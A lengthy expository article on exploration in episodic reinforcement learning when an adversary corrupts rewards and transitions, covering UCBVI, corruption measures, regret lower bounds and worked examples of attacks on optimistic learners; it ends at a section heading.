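# Exploration in episodic reinforcement learning when rewards and transitions are corrupted

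## Episodic reinforcement learning and how corruption is measured

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns a task by acting, observing what happens and collecting numerical rewards. In the episodic form, the agent attempts the same task many times. Each attempt lasts a fixed number of steps, and the environment returns to its starting point between attempts. Nearly all the theory assumes that the environment's rules don't change, so the same action in the same situation always has the same probability of producing each reward and each next situation.

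Real-world data are often corrupted. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) give the examples of click fraud in online advertising, patients in clinical trials who do not follow their prescriptions, and attacks on agents that play computer games. They asked what an agent can guarantee when an adversary tampers with rewards and transitions in some of the episodes. Later work has found that corrupted transitions are harder to handle than corrupted rewards, and that standard exploration methods must change to withstand them. Any such guarantee compares a learner under attack with one that is not, so we describe the uncorrupted problem first.

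### States, values and a small river

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has S states and A actions. In state s, the agent picks an action a, receives a reward r(s,a) between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). This probability depends only on the current state and action. An episode lasts H steps, and the agent plays K episodes.

A policy π assigns an action, or a probability distribution over actions, to each state at each step. Its value V_h^π(s) is the reward the agent can expect from step h to the end of the episode if it stands in s and follows π. The Q-function Q_h^π(s,a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards. For the best policy, marked with a star, the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

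Q_h⋆(s,a) = r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a) V_{h+1}⋆(s′), with V_h⋆(s) = max over a of Q_h⋆(s,a),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the value after step H is zero. Anyone who knows r and P can therefore find the best policy by starting at the last step and working backwards.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a small environment named RiverSwim. This section uses a version with five states in a row and episodes of H = 5 steps. The agent starts in state 1. Moving left always works. Moving right works with probability 0.8 and otherwise carries the agent one state to the left, or leaves it in place if it is in state 1. Any action in state 5 earns a reward of 1, and actions in the other states earn nothing. Reaching state 5 in time to collect the reward takes four successful moves right in a row, which leaves one step to collect it.

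We can compute the values backwards from step 5, where state 5 is worth 1. In state 4 at step 4, going right is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and going left is worth 0 because no time remains to reach state 5. In state 3 at step 3, going right is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Each earlier step multiplies the value by another 0.8, so state 1 at step 1 is worth 0.8⁴ = 0.4096.

The same value can be computed from the occupancy measure, the probability that a policy visits each state and action at each step, by multiplying each occupancy by its reward and summing. For example, an agent that always goes right is in state 2 at step 2 with probability 0.8, in state 3 at step 3 with probability 0.64, and in state 5 at step 5 with probability 0.4096. Proofs often use these occupancies. *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026), for instance, bounds part of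 the regret under corruption using the total occupancy of actions other than the optimal one.

Regret is the running total of what the agent gives up by not playing the best policy from the start:

Regret = Σ (V⋆ − V^{π_k}), summed over episodes k = 1, …, K,

with both values taken from the initial state. An agent that always goes left in the river loses 0.4096 per episode for ever, and its regret grows in proportion to K. Learning means that regret grows more slowly than K, so that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

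### Optimistic value iteration

Trying actions at random is a poor way to learn the river. A random agent advances with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 at each step and reaches state 5 in about one episode in 39. In a river of 20 states, where a move right succeeds with probability 0.95, it would reach the far end about once in 1.4 million episodes. Belomestny and colleagues use the example to show that Q-learning with occasional random actions, a common learning rule, can take a number of episodes that grows as 2^S to obtain any reward.

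The remedy is to deliberately send the agent to parts of the environment it knows little about. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) introduced the reference algorithm, UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration). Before each episode, UCBVI does the following:

1. It builds an empirical model. If N(s,a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s, the estimate P̂(s′|s,a) is the fraction of those visits that led to s′. Unknown rewards get the same treatment, by averaging.
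2. It computes a bonus b(s,a) of order H√(log(SAHK/δ)/N(s,a)), where δ is the probability of failure that the designer will accept.
3. It runs the Bellman recursion backwards on the empirical model with the bonus added: Q̄_h(s,a) = min{H, r̂(s,a) + Σ P̂(s′|s,a) V̄_{h+1}(s′) + b(s,a)}, with V̄_h(s) the largest Q̄_h(s,a) over actions. An action the agent has never tried in a state gets the maximum, H.
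4. It plays the greedy policy for the whole episode, taking in each state the action with the largest Q̄, and adds what it observed to the data.

An average of N independent draws, each between 0 and H, typically misses the true mean by about H/√N, so a bonus of that order covers the empirical model's error when applied to the true value function V⋆. By backward induction, Q̄ is then at least as large as Q⋆ everywhere, with high probability. This property is called optimism, because the agent overestimates the value of every option, especially those it has hardly tried. The agent loses nothing if the policy that looks best is in fact the best. Otherwise, it visits the states and actions it overestimated, which raises their counts and shrinks their bonuses.

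The bonuses fall slowly. With the constants from Belomestny and colleagues, K = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, the bonus in the river is about 42/√N. It stays above the cap of 5 for the first 70 visits and is still 0.42 after ten thousand, slightly more than the total value of the task. The bounds that follow describe growth rates and are not forecasts for an instance of this size.

The square root of K comes from adding up the bonuses. As long as optimism holds, the loss in an episode is at most V̄_1 − V^{π_k}, the gap between the agent's optimistic value estimate and the true value of its policy. Up to constants and smaller terms, this gap equals the sum of the bonuses along the path, so the n-th visit to a given state and action adds about H/√n. Over N visits, these terms sum to H(1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N), which is at most 2H√N. The agent makes KH visits across SA state-action pairs, and the total is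 largest when the visits are spread evenly. The resulting bound is 2H√(SA·KH), which is of order H^{3/2}√(SAK).

That is the leading term, up to logarithmic factors, of the bound that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove for this bonus. The main difficulty in their proof is that the optimistic values V̄ depend on the same data as P̂, so the argument about independent draws does not apply to them directly. They apply it instead to V⋆, which is fixed, and bound the difference separately, which adds a term of order H²S²A that grows only logarithmically with K. A finer bonus, built from the observed variance of the next state's value, reduces the leading term to H√(SAK).

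In the worst case, no algorithm can keep its total loss from growing at least as fast as √K. *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* (Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) constructs environments in which only one action, in one state and at one step, raises the chance of reaching a good state, by a small ε. There are on the order of HSA candidates for that action, and each takes about 1/ε² attempts to tell a real advantage from luck, so finding the right one takes about HSA/ε² episodes. Until then, the agent loses about εH per episode. If ε is √(HSA/K), the search takes all K episodes and the total loss is of order √(H³SAK).

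This lower bound applies when transitions may differ from step to step. When they are the same at every step, the lower bound is √(H²SAK), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues match for large K with their finer bonus. For step-dependent transitions, UCBVI reaches the optimal rate only when K is at least about S³AH³. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement with a different optimistic algorithm, whose regret is of order min{√(SAH³K), HK} for every K, up to logarithmic factors. Since this settles the uncorrupted rate, a bound for a corrupted environment should reduce to roughly √K when the corruption vanishes.

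### What the adversary may do

In the corrupted setting of Lykouris and colleagues, one fixed MDP, the nominal MDP, generates every uncorrupted episode. Before episode k, the learner commits to a randomised policy, which is a probability distribution over ordinary policies. The adversary sees this distribution and everything that happened in earlier episodes, then decides whether to corrupt the episode. If it does, it may substitute any MDP with the same states and actions, even one whose rewards and transitions differ from step to step. The learner then draws a policy from its distribution and plays it.

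The learner sees only the states it visits and the rewards it receives. It is never told the nominal MDP, what the adversary did, or which episodes were uncorrupted. It does not know in advance how much corruption to expect, and the adversary may apply all of it at the start, when an optimistic learner does most of its exploring.

An adversary's power depends heavily on what it knows when it acts. A weak adversary fixes the corruption before the learner draws its policy or action, and a strong one fixes it afterwards. Suppose a learner in state 4 of the river goes right only one time in ten. A weak adversary must tamper with about ten episodes that reach state 4 to falsify one observation of that move. A strong adversary can wait until the learner has gone right and tamper once. Randomising therefore protects only against weak adversaries. UCBVI lacks this protection because its data determine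 its policy, so even a weak adversary knows which action it will take in every state, though not which states it will reach by chance.

The adversary in the work of Lykouris and colleagues is weak, because it sees the learner's distribution but not the draw from it. The adversary in Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, is also weak, because it chooses each episode's corruption from the history up to the end of the previous episode. Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021), in *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, give one algorithm for the weak adversary, which they call "non-cheated", and another for the strong one, which they call "cheated". The strong adversary may see the learner's state and action at every step before it chooses the corruption. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust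 Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, also assume a strong adversary that acts after seeing the learner's action. They point out that their guarantees therefore apply in the setting of Wei and colleagues, but not the reverse.

### Three measures of corruption

Every bound in this literature contains a quantity C, the total corruption, but papers define C differently. One corrupted episode of the river shows how much the definitions differ. In this episode, the adversary makes two changes. Going left from state 1 at step 1 now gives a reward of 0.3 instead of 0, and going right from state 4 at step 4 now succeeds with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8. The probability of slipping back from state 4 rises by the same 0.2, so this transition distribution changes by 0.4 in L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes in its probabilities.

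Lykouris and colleagues count corrupted episodes. This one adds 1 to C, as would any other change, however small or sweeping.

Chen and colleagues measure the size of the corruption, with separate totals for rewards and transitions. At each step they take the largest change to any reward, over all states and actions, and add these changes up over the steps of the episode. They do the same for transitions, measuring each change by L1 distance. The river episode adds 0.3 to the reward total C_rew and 0.4 to the transition total C_tr. If the adversary had altered the reward by 0.3 at all five steps, C_rew would have risen by 1.5.

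Wei and colleagues measure changes to rewards and transitions with a single number, defined using the Bellman operator. This operator takes any values V for the next states and returns r(s,a) + Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′) for every state and action. The corruption of an episode is H times the largest gap between the nominal operator and the corrupted one, over all state-action pairs and all V with values between 0 and 1. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1/H, so the total reward in an episode is at most 1.

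On that scale, the reward change of 0.3 becomes 0.3/5 = 0.06. For the transition change, the gap is largest when V is 1 at the state that gained probability and 0 at the state that lost it. This gap is 0.2, half the L1 distance. Because the two changes are at different state-action pairs, only the larger one counts, and the corruption of the episode is 5 × max(0.06, 0.2) = 1. If both changes were at the same pair, they would add up, and the corruption would be 5 × (0.06 + 0.2) = 1.3.

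Two bounds that look alike may therefore give different guarantees. If an adversary changes one reward by 0.001 in each of 1,000 episodes, the number of corrupted episodes is 1,000, but C_rew is only 1. Replacing the whole MDP in a single episode adds 1 to the number of corrupted episodes but can add up to 2 to C_tr for every step.

Wei and colleagues note that the Bellman measure is never smaller than the change in any policy's value, and in the river it is far larger. The corruption lowers the value of always going right from 0.4096 to 0.3072 and raises the value of going left at the first step from 0 to 0.3. On their scale, the larger change is 0.06, while the measured corruption is 1. Some of this margin has a purpose, because a learner like UCBVI applies its model to its own estimates V̄, not to the true values, and early on those estimates can be high in the states that a false transition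 leads to.

Ye and colleagues also measure the change in the Bellman operator, but along a sequence of states and actions rather than at the worst state-action pair. They note that when regret is computed without corruption, only the sequence the agent produces matters. An agent that goes right at once never meets the altered reward, and if it slips before reaching state 4, it never meets the altered transition either, so their measure counts no corruption in that episode. This measure suits a strong adversary, which can wait to see where the agent goes and has no reason to tamper anywhere else. Wei and colleagues use both the plain sum over episodes and a second total based on the root mean square, C_rms, which becomes important for linear models.

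### Why regret refers to the nominal MDP

Lykouris and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Wei and colleagues all measure regret in the nominal MDP, even for corrupted episodes. In the corrupted river episode, an agent that goes left at once earns 0.3, yet its regret for the episode is the full 0.4096. Designers usually want this, because fraudulent clicks are not revenue and a policy that chases them is bad even when it seems to do well. The nominal MDP also provides one fixed target, whereas the best policy for the corrupted environments may change from one episode to the next for reasons the learner cannot observe. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) reviews a later line of work that measures regret in the corrupted model instead. Ye and colleagues also define regret with the values of the corrupted model, and mention the uncorrupted version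 as a variant in a footnote.

Lykouris and colleagues start from the more demanding definition of regret, which compares the learner with the best policy for each episode's MDP, corrupted or not, chosen with advance knowledge of that MDP. This matches regret against the nominal MDP in every uncorrupted episode. In a corrupted episode, the learner's regret is at most H, because the total reward is at most H. With C corrupted episodes, regret under the more demanding definition is therefore at most the nominal regret plus CH.

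The extra term is unavoidable. Suppose actions have no influence on the next state, so that each episode amounts to H separate one-step choices. At every step of the first C episodes, the adversary assigns reward 1 to the action the learner is least likely to take and 0 to all others. The learner takes the rewarded action with probability at most 1/A, so its expected regret is at least (1 − 1/A)H per episode against a benchmark that always takes that action. Every algorithm therefore has regret of order CH against this benchmark, and a bound on regret in the nominal MDP leaves out this common term.

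## Why corrupted transitions are harder than corrupted rewards

A learner can keep its regret to order √K over K episodes even if an adversary changes every reward in every episode. An adversary that can also change the transitions can force regret that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Both statements concern unlimited corruption, where there is no nominal MDP to use as a benchmark. Unless the text mentions the nominal MDP, regret in this section therefore compares the learner with the best fixed policy over the K episodes as the adversary set them.

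### Fixed transitions keep value linear in the rewards

If the transitions never change, a policy π has the same occupancy measure q^π in every episode, however the rewards change. The policy's value in episode k, Σ q_h^π(s,a) r_{k,h}(s,a), is therefore linear in that episode's rewards.

The adversary chooses the rewards r_k, and the learner chooses q from the set of all occupancy measures, which is convex and stays the same throughout. Choosing points from a fixed convex set against changing linear payoffs is a standard problem in online learning, and mirror descent is a standard solution. Zimin and Neu (2013) brought it to MDPs. The method is easier to state with losses, ℓ = 1 − r. In each episode, the learner does the following:

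1. It turns its current occupancy measure q_k into a policy. In each state, the probability of an action is that action's share of the state's occupancy.
2. It plays the policy and estimates every loss. For a state and action it visited at step h, the estimate is the observed loss divided by q_{k,h}(s,a). For all others, the estimate is zero.
3. It picks the next measure q_{k+1} by minimising η⟨q, ℓ̂_k⟩ + KL(q‖q_k) over the fixed set. The first term is the estimated loss of q, multiplied by a learning rate η. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises large departures from q_k.

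The division in step 2 is called importance weighting, and it makes up for the losses the learner did not see. If the learner takes an action in some state with probability 0.1, it observes that loss in about one episode out of ten and counts it ten times, so the estimate is right on average.

The regret comes from two sources. Moving from a uniform start to the best policy adds about H log(SA)/η. Noise in the estimates adds about ηHSAK, because the squared estimates, weighted by q_k, average at most 1 for each of the HSA combinations of step, state and action. Setting η near 1/√(SAK) balances the two terms and gives a total of H√(SAK), up to logarithmic factors. The argument doesn't require the rewards to follow any pattern.

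A learner that does not know the transitions cannot compute q_k. Chi Jin and colleagues (2020) instead divide the observed losses by the largest occupancy that any transition model consistent with the data would allow. This tends to underestimate the losses, so rarely visited states look attractive and the learner visits them, much as it would under UCBVI. The regret rises to H²S√(AK), which is still of order √K. For a learner that sees the whole reward function after each episode, *Improved Regret via Variance-Aware Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Schlisselberg, Cohen and Mansour, 2026) reduces the leading term to H²√(SAK), after conversion to S states per step. This is only a factor of √H above the √(H³SAK) lower bound for environments in which nothing changes.

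In many applications, rewards usually follow a fixed distribution and deviate only occasionally. For known transitions, Tiancheng Jin and Luo (2020) designed an algorithm that keeps the √K guarantee against arbitrary rewards and learns much faster when the rewards are stable. With Huang (2021), they did the same for unknown transitions. Wei and colleagues conclude from these results that learners can handle adversarial rewards "almost without price".

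A recent bound of this type appears in *Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, for a learner that updates its action probabilities separately in each state. When an adversary corrupts otherwise stable losses, the regret is of order U + √(UC), plus lower-order terms. Here C adds up, over steps and episodes, the largest change to any loss at that step, in expectation. U is the regret the learner would have without corruption, and it grows only as log²K. If the learner sees all the losses after each episode,

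U = H²S²A log²K / Δ_min,

where S counts the states of all steps together and Δ_min is the smallest gap in Q-value between a best action and any other. Under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the losses along its own path, U has the same form with a larger polynomial factor. With known transitions, earlier work had already reached a smaller U, the sum of H² log²K/Δ(s,a) over all suboptimal actions, where Δ(s,a) is the gap of that particular action.

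The square root comes from combining a lower and an upper bound on the regret R. Let N be the expected number of suboptimal actions the learner takes. Each one adds at least Δ_min to the regret on the uncorrupted losses, and corruption can reduce the total by at most 2C, so R ≥ Δ_min N − 2C. Algorithms of this type also satisfy R ≤ √(UΔ_min N), up to constants. Together, these bounds give R² ≤ U(R + 2C), and therefore R ≤ U + √(2UC).

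This R is measured on the corrupted losses. Regret in the nominal MDP can be larger by 2C, and since √(UC) is at most (U + C)/2, the nominal regret is of order U + C. Wei and colleagues make a similar conversion for the 2021 algorithm and list its regret bound as min{GapComplexity, √K} + C, where GapComplexity sums inverse gaps between actions. With corrupted rewards, each unit of corruption therefore adds about one unit of regret.

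### A transition error is multiplied by the value of what follows

Take one policy π and two MDPs, a nominal one with rewards r and transitions P, and a corrupted one with r′ and P′. Call the policy's values in them V and V′. If π takes action a in state s at step h, the Bellman equation gives

V′_h(s) − V_h(s) = r′(s,a) − r(s,a) + Σ P′(s′|s,a)V′_{h+1}(s′) − Σ P(s′|s,a)V_{h+1}(s′).

Adding and subtracting Σ P(s′|s,a)V′_{h+1}(s′) splits the right-hand side into three pieces:

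[r′(s,a) − r(s,a)] + Σ (P′ − P)(s′|s,a) V′_{h+1}(s′) + Σ P(s′|s,a) [V′_{h+1}(s′) − V_{h+1}(s′)].

The last piece is the original difference one step later, averaged over the states to which the nominal MDP leads. Repeating the substitution until the episode ends gives the value-difference identity:

V′_1 − V_1 = Σ q_h^π(s,a) { r′(s,a) − r(s,a) + Σ (P′ − P)(s′|s,a) V′_{h+1}(s′) },

where the outer sum runs over steps, states and actions, and q^π is the occupancy measure in the nominal MDP.

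A reward error enters this sum once, weighted by the chance of encountering it, while a transition error is multiplied by the value of the next state. Shifting probability δ from one next state to another changes the value by δ times the difference between the two states' values, which can be as much as H − h.

In a ten-step episode, an agent tries to pass through a chain of three doors, one at each of the first three steps. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, and a failure leaves the agent in a dead end for the rest of the episode. A vault behind the third door pays 1 at each of the seven remaining steps. The expected reward for going forward is 0.9³ × 7 ≈ 5.10.

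Suppose the adversary lowers the vault's reward by 0.2 at one step. The agent is in the vault at that step with probability 0.729, so the value falls by 0.729 × 0.2 ≈ 0.15. If the adversary instead lowers the first door's success probability by 0.2, the loss is larger. Passing that door is worth 0.81 × 7 = 5.67, so the value falls by 0.2 × 5.67 ≈ 1.13, nearly eight times as much.

The harm from one false transition also depends on what the adversary does at every other step of the episode, because a path's probability is a product of transition probabilities. Lowering one door to 0.7 reduces the value by 1.13, and three times that is 3.40. Lowering all three doors to 0.7 leaves a value of 0.7³ × 7 = 2.40, a loss of 2.70. By contrast, reward corruption is additive, so lowering the vault's reward at three steps reduces the value by exactly three times as much as lowering it at one.

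The corruption measure of Wei and colleagues includes the same factor of H, since changing a single transition can add H to an episode's corruption, compared with at most 1 for a single reward.

With corrupted rewards, a learner can achieve √K regret against an unlimited adversary, but this guarantee does not carry over in the same form to corrupted transitions. The extra factor of H is modest and would only multiply the effect of corruption by H, leaving √K regret with a larger constant. The guarantee fails because of what the learner observes and what its performance is compared with.

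### Diverted trajectories and moving occupancies

A false transition sends the agent to a different state, which changes what it can observe for the rest of the episode. A false reward corrupts only one observation, because the agent still reaches the same states with the same probabilities. In the chain, shutting the first door for an episode gives the agent one false observation and prevents every observation it would have made behind that door. If each of the three doors opens with probability 0.7 instead of 0.9, the agent enters the vault in about 343 of 1,000 episodes instead of 729.

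The missing visits also distort the estimates of uncorrupted losses. Importance weighting divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it. If the learner estimates that it reaches the vault with probability 0.729 but actually reaches it with probability 0.343, its loss estimates there will average 0.343/0.729 = 47% of the true losses. Corrupted rewards alone cannot cause this error, because the division is correct as long as the transitions are uncorrupted.

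Besides biasing estimates, corrupted transitions undermine mirror descent, which needs a fixed set to search and a fixed point in that set to approach. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* points out that the benchmark policy has a different occupancy measure in each episode, even though the policy itself is fixed. The set of achievable occupancy measures also changes.

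Policy-optimisation methods face the same obstacle. They run a small learner in every state. When transitions are fixed, the total regret is a sum of these learners' regrets, each weighted by the benchmark policy's occupancy of that state, so it is small if every local regret is small. When transitions change, the weights change too, and the adversary can make the benchmark policy reach a state mainly in episodes where the local learner favours the wrong action. A learner that does well on average in that state may then do badly in the episodes with the largest weights.

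These are failures of particular methods. A series of papers since 2013 has worked out whether any method can succeed against arbitrary transitions.

### Hardness when every transition may change

Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013) assumed generous feedback, in which the learner sees the complete loss and transition functions after each episode. The learner can then compute what every policy would have lost, so it no longer needs occupancy measures. It can instead run Hedge, which keeps a weight for each deterministic policy, shrinks the weights of policies that did badly, and draws the next policy with probability proportional to its weight. With N options whose losses are at most H, Hedge has regret of order H√(K log N). There are A^{HS} deterministic policies, so log N = HS log A, and the regret is of order √(H³SK log A).

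Hedge therefore needs a modest number of episodes but a lot of computation. Even the five-state river, with five steps and two actions, has 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, policies to weigh. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues showed that sublinear regret in this setting is computationally hard for any algorithm to achieve, even with full information.

Without full information, more computing power does not help. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied games in which an opponent's hidden actions affect the next state, so that from the learner's side the transitions can change arbitrarily. The learner sees only its own path. With two states and two actions, they proved a lower bound of order √(2^H K), and Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) also proved that the regret must be exponential in H. The 2026 paper on partially adversarial transitions extends the construction to any number of actions:

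1. Before learning starts, the adversary draws a secret sequence of H actions at random. There are A^H possible sequences.
2. The environment has two states, 1 and 2. For every step of every episode, the adversary flips a fair coin to decide which of them is "good" at that step. The other is "bad".
3. From the good state, the secret action for that step leads to the next step's good state, and any other action leads to the bad one. From the bad state, every action leads to the next bad state.
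4. At the end, the agent suffers a loss of 1 with probability 1/2 − ε if it played the entire secret sequence, and with probability 1/2 otherwise.

The agent sees whether it is in state 1 or state 2, but fresh coin flips decide what those numbers mean. Whatever the agent does, the numbers it observes look like coin flips, so it cannot tell from them whether its actions so far were right. It can learn only from the final loss, which depends only on whether the whole action sequence was correct. The agent therefore faces a bandit problem (a repeated choice among options with unknown average losses) with one option for each of the A^H action sequences.

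The argument behind the lower bound for uncorrupted environments then applies, with A^H candidates in place of HSA. Setting ε to order √(A^H/K) makes the search last all K episodes, with regret of about εK = √(A^H K). The benchmark is a very simple policy that plays the secret action at each step, regardless of the state.

Much of the difficulty comes from changing which state is labeled good and which bad between episodes. Suppose the labels at each step were instead the same in every episode, with two actions and twenty steps. The transitions would be deterministic, and the agent could map them in at most 80 episodes by trying each action once in each state at each step. Both actions have the same effect in the bad state but different effects in the good state, so the map would reveal every secret action except the last, which the agent would have to learn from the losses. When the labels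 change, the agent has to search among 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, complete action sequences.

For larger state spaces, the construction splits the S states into pairs and gives each pair its own secret sequence and its own share of the episodes. The lower bound becomes √(SA^H K). The same paper sets out the rates for each combination of feedback, all against the best policy whose action depends only on the step and the current state:

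| Losses the learner sees | Transitions the learner sees | Regret achieved | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | √(H³SK log A) | √(H³SK log A) |
| Own path only | All | √(H³S²AK log A) | √(H³SAK) |
| All | Own path only | As in the next row | √(SA^{H−1}K) |
| Own path only | Own path only | √(H³SA^H K log A) | √(SA^H K) |

The rate is exponential only when the learner sees the transitions along its own path but not where other actions would have led, because it then cannot work out what another policy would have earned. Hiding the losses adds only a polynomial factor.

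Even when the learner sees the transitions, changing them makes learning statistically harder, though only mildly. In each block of episodes, the adversary can bring the agent to a particular state and step and pose a new problem there, with a loss of order H at stake. This creates about HS separate problems instead of the S possible with fixed transitions, and raises the lower bound by a factor of √H. The argument holds even if the learner knows all the transitions in advance.

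The algorithm in the last row, which nearly attains the lower bound, is a version of Hedge with importance weighting. After each episode, it assigns the observed loss to every policy that would have taken the same actions on that path. Because these policies share an observation, the noise grows with the number of possible action sequences, A^H, rather than the number of policies, A^{HS}. Up to logarithmic factors, the proof gives an upper bound of H^{3/2}√(SA^H K), which matches the exponential part of the lower bound but leaves a polynomial gap in H. The paper omits the H^{3/2} factor when it states the result and calls it matching.

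All these bounds use a benchmark policy that depends only on the current state, not on the path to it. With fixed transitions, this restriction doesn't reduce the best achievable reward, because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. With changing transitions, the path so far can reveal what the adversary has chosen for the current episode. Suppose odd episodes lead through state x to state z, where going left earns a reward, and even episodes lead through y to z, where going right earns it. A policy that depends only on the current state earns the reward half the time, while one that also takes into account whether the path went through x or y always earns it.

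Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, show that in general the optimal policy must depend on history, and they use the best history-dependent policy as the benchmark. Their algorithm has regret of order √((SA)^H K), which is sublinear in K even when transitions are arbitrary, and they prove a matching lower bound. In the river, with SA = 10, the factor (SA)^H is 100,000 for episodes of five steps and 10²⁰ for episodes of twenty. Until K exceeds that factor, the bound is weaker than the trivial bound of K, which holds because the agent loses at most 1 per episode.

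### Regret that grows with the amount of corruption

The adversary in the secret-sequence construction uses coin flips to decide where each action leads, so at a typical step the transitions differ from those of any fixed model by at least 1 in L1 distance. Over K episodes, C_tr is therefore at least of order HK. Click fraud or a few non-compliant patients would cause far less corruption. An adversary that alters one episode in a thousand leaves most of the data intact, but a guarantee designed for the worst case is no stronger when corruption is this rare.

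Researchers therefore look for bounds that start at the uncorrupted rate and worsen gradually as C rises. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, 2023) obtains regret of order √K plus the total transition corruption, allowing arbitrary losses and measuring regret in the corrupted environment. Wei and colleagues measure regret in the nominal MDP and obtain √K + C, and a lower bound shows that the term linear in C is unavoidable. Both results are consistent with the exponential lower bounds, because when C is of order K they allow regret proportional to K, which any learner can achieve.

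Wang and colleagues object to bounds of this form for that reason. Which guarantee is better depends on the amount of corruption and the length of the episode. Leaving constants aside, for the river with five steps and a million episodes, √((SA)^H K) is about 316,000. The bound √K + C is smaller unless C exceeds roughly that figure, which would require changing nearly a third of the episodes by a full unit each. With twenty steps, √((SA)^H K) is 10¹³, far above the million the agent could lose at most, so only √K + C gives a useful guarantee.

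A more practical weakness of bounds in terms of C is that they become vacuous when the transition at a single step is arbitrary in every episode. C then grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K, even though the rest of the environment can still be learned.

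## How corruption defeats optimism and plain action elimination

The exponential lower bounds need an adversary that alters nearly every episode. Standard algorithms fail under far less corruption. Over K episodes, their regret can grow linearly in K even when the number of false observations grows only as log K.

In 2019, researchers had two well-understood rules for exploring an unknown environment. Optimism, the rule behind UCBVI, chooses the action with the highest plausible value. Action elimination tries all the actions that may still be optimal equally often, and discards an action once the data show it is worse. Optimism works over long episodes but fails under corruption. Researchers had made elimination robust to corruption, but only in single-step problems.

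### About a hundred false rewards

With one state and one step per episode, the problem is a bandit, and its actions are usually called arms. Suppose the better of two arms gives a reward of 0.9 on average and the other always gives 0.5. The learner has K = 10⁶ rounds and uses UCB (upper confidence bound), the bandit algorithm that UCBVI extends. In each round, it pulls the arm with the highest index. An arm's index is its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln K / n), where n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm.

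An adversary now replaces every reward from the better arm with zero. The arm's index is then only its bonus, √(27.6/n), which drops below 0.5 at the 111th zero. The other arm's index always exceeds 0.5, because its average is exactly 0.5 and its bonus is positive. The learner therefore cannot pull the better arm more than 111 times. In a million rounds it pulls that arm only 109 times, because the other arm's bonus keeps its index slightly above 0.5. The learner loses 0.4 in almost every round, about 400,000 in total, although the adversary has changed the rewards by a total of only about 98. Extending the run to a billion rounds raises the threshold only from 111 zeros to 166.

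Optimism corrects overestimates because overestimated arms attract more pulls. An underestimated arm gets no more pulls, so its error is never corrected. The bonus is meant to prevent underestimation, but it is only large enough to cover random noise, not corruption. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) also attributes the failure to the determinism of optimistic algorithms, which lets even a weak adversary predict the next arm.

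The bonus in this example depends on K and never increases. In many versions of UCB, it contains the logarithm of the current round instead, so the learner occasionally returns to a neglected arm. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that these returns offer little protection, even against an attacker who doesn't know the arms' true means. The attacker picks a target arm, and whenever the learner pulls a different arm, subtracts just enough from the reward to keep that arm's average a margin Δ₀ below a cautious estimate of the target's average. With high probability, the learner then pulls each non-target arm at most 2 + 9(σ²/Δ₀²) ln K times, where σ measures the noise in the rewards. If Δ₀ equals σ and there are a million rounds, the limit is about 126 pulls per non-target arm.

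The total corruption this attack needs grows as log K. If the attacker knows the number of rounds in advance, Jun and colleagues reduce it to order √(log K). *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) also gives an attack that needs corruption of that order, and the first lower bound on how much an attack needs. These attacks need little corruption because they lower the rewards of arms that the learner then stops pulling. An attacker who instead raised the target arm's rewards would have to corrupt nearly every round.

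### A shut door hides what lies behind it

UCBVI has the same weakness, and corrupted transitions make it worse. In the earlier ten-step chain of three doors with a vault at the end, going forward is worth about 5.10. Suppose the agent can instead enter a side room that pays 0.2 at each of the ten steps, or 2 in total.

Whenever the learner is about to try the first door, the adversary shuts it, and the learner falls into the dead end. The estimated probability of passing the door is therefore zero. UCBVI still gives the rooms behind the door the maximum value, H, because it has never visited them. But the Bellman recursion multiplies that value by zero, so it doesn't affect the choice at the start. Only the bonuses on the door itself and in the dead end still encourage the learner to try the door.

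If the bonus is exactly H√(ln(SAHK/δ)/N), with six states, two actions, a million episodes and δ = 0.01, the estimate for going forward falls below 2 after about 16,000 attempts, most of which go toward shrinking the bonuses in the dead end. The learner chooses the side room from then on and loses 3.10 per episode, or about three million in total. The adversary has corrupted only one transition in each of 1.6% of the episodes. To hide the vault by corrupting rewards alone, it would have to let the learner in and falsify seven rewards per visit.

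Larger bonuses would prevent this only if the designer knew how much corruption to expect.

### How elimination withstands corruption in bandits

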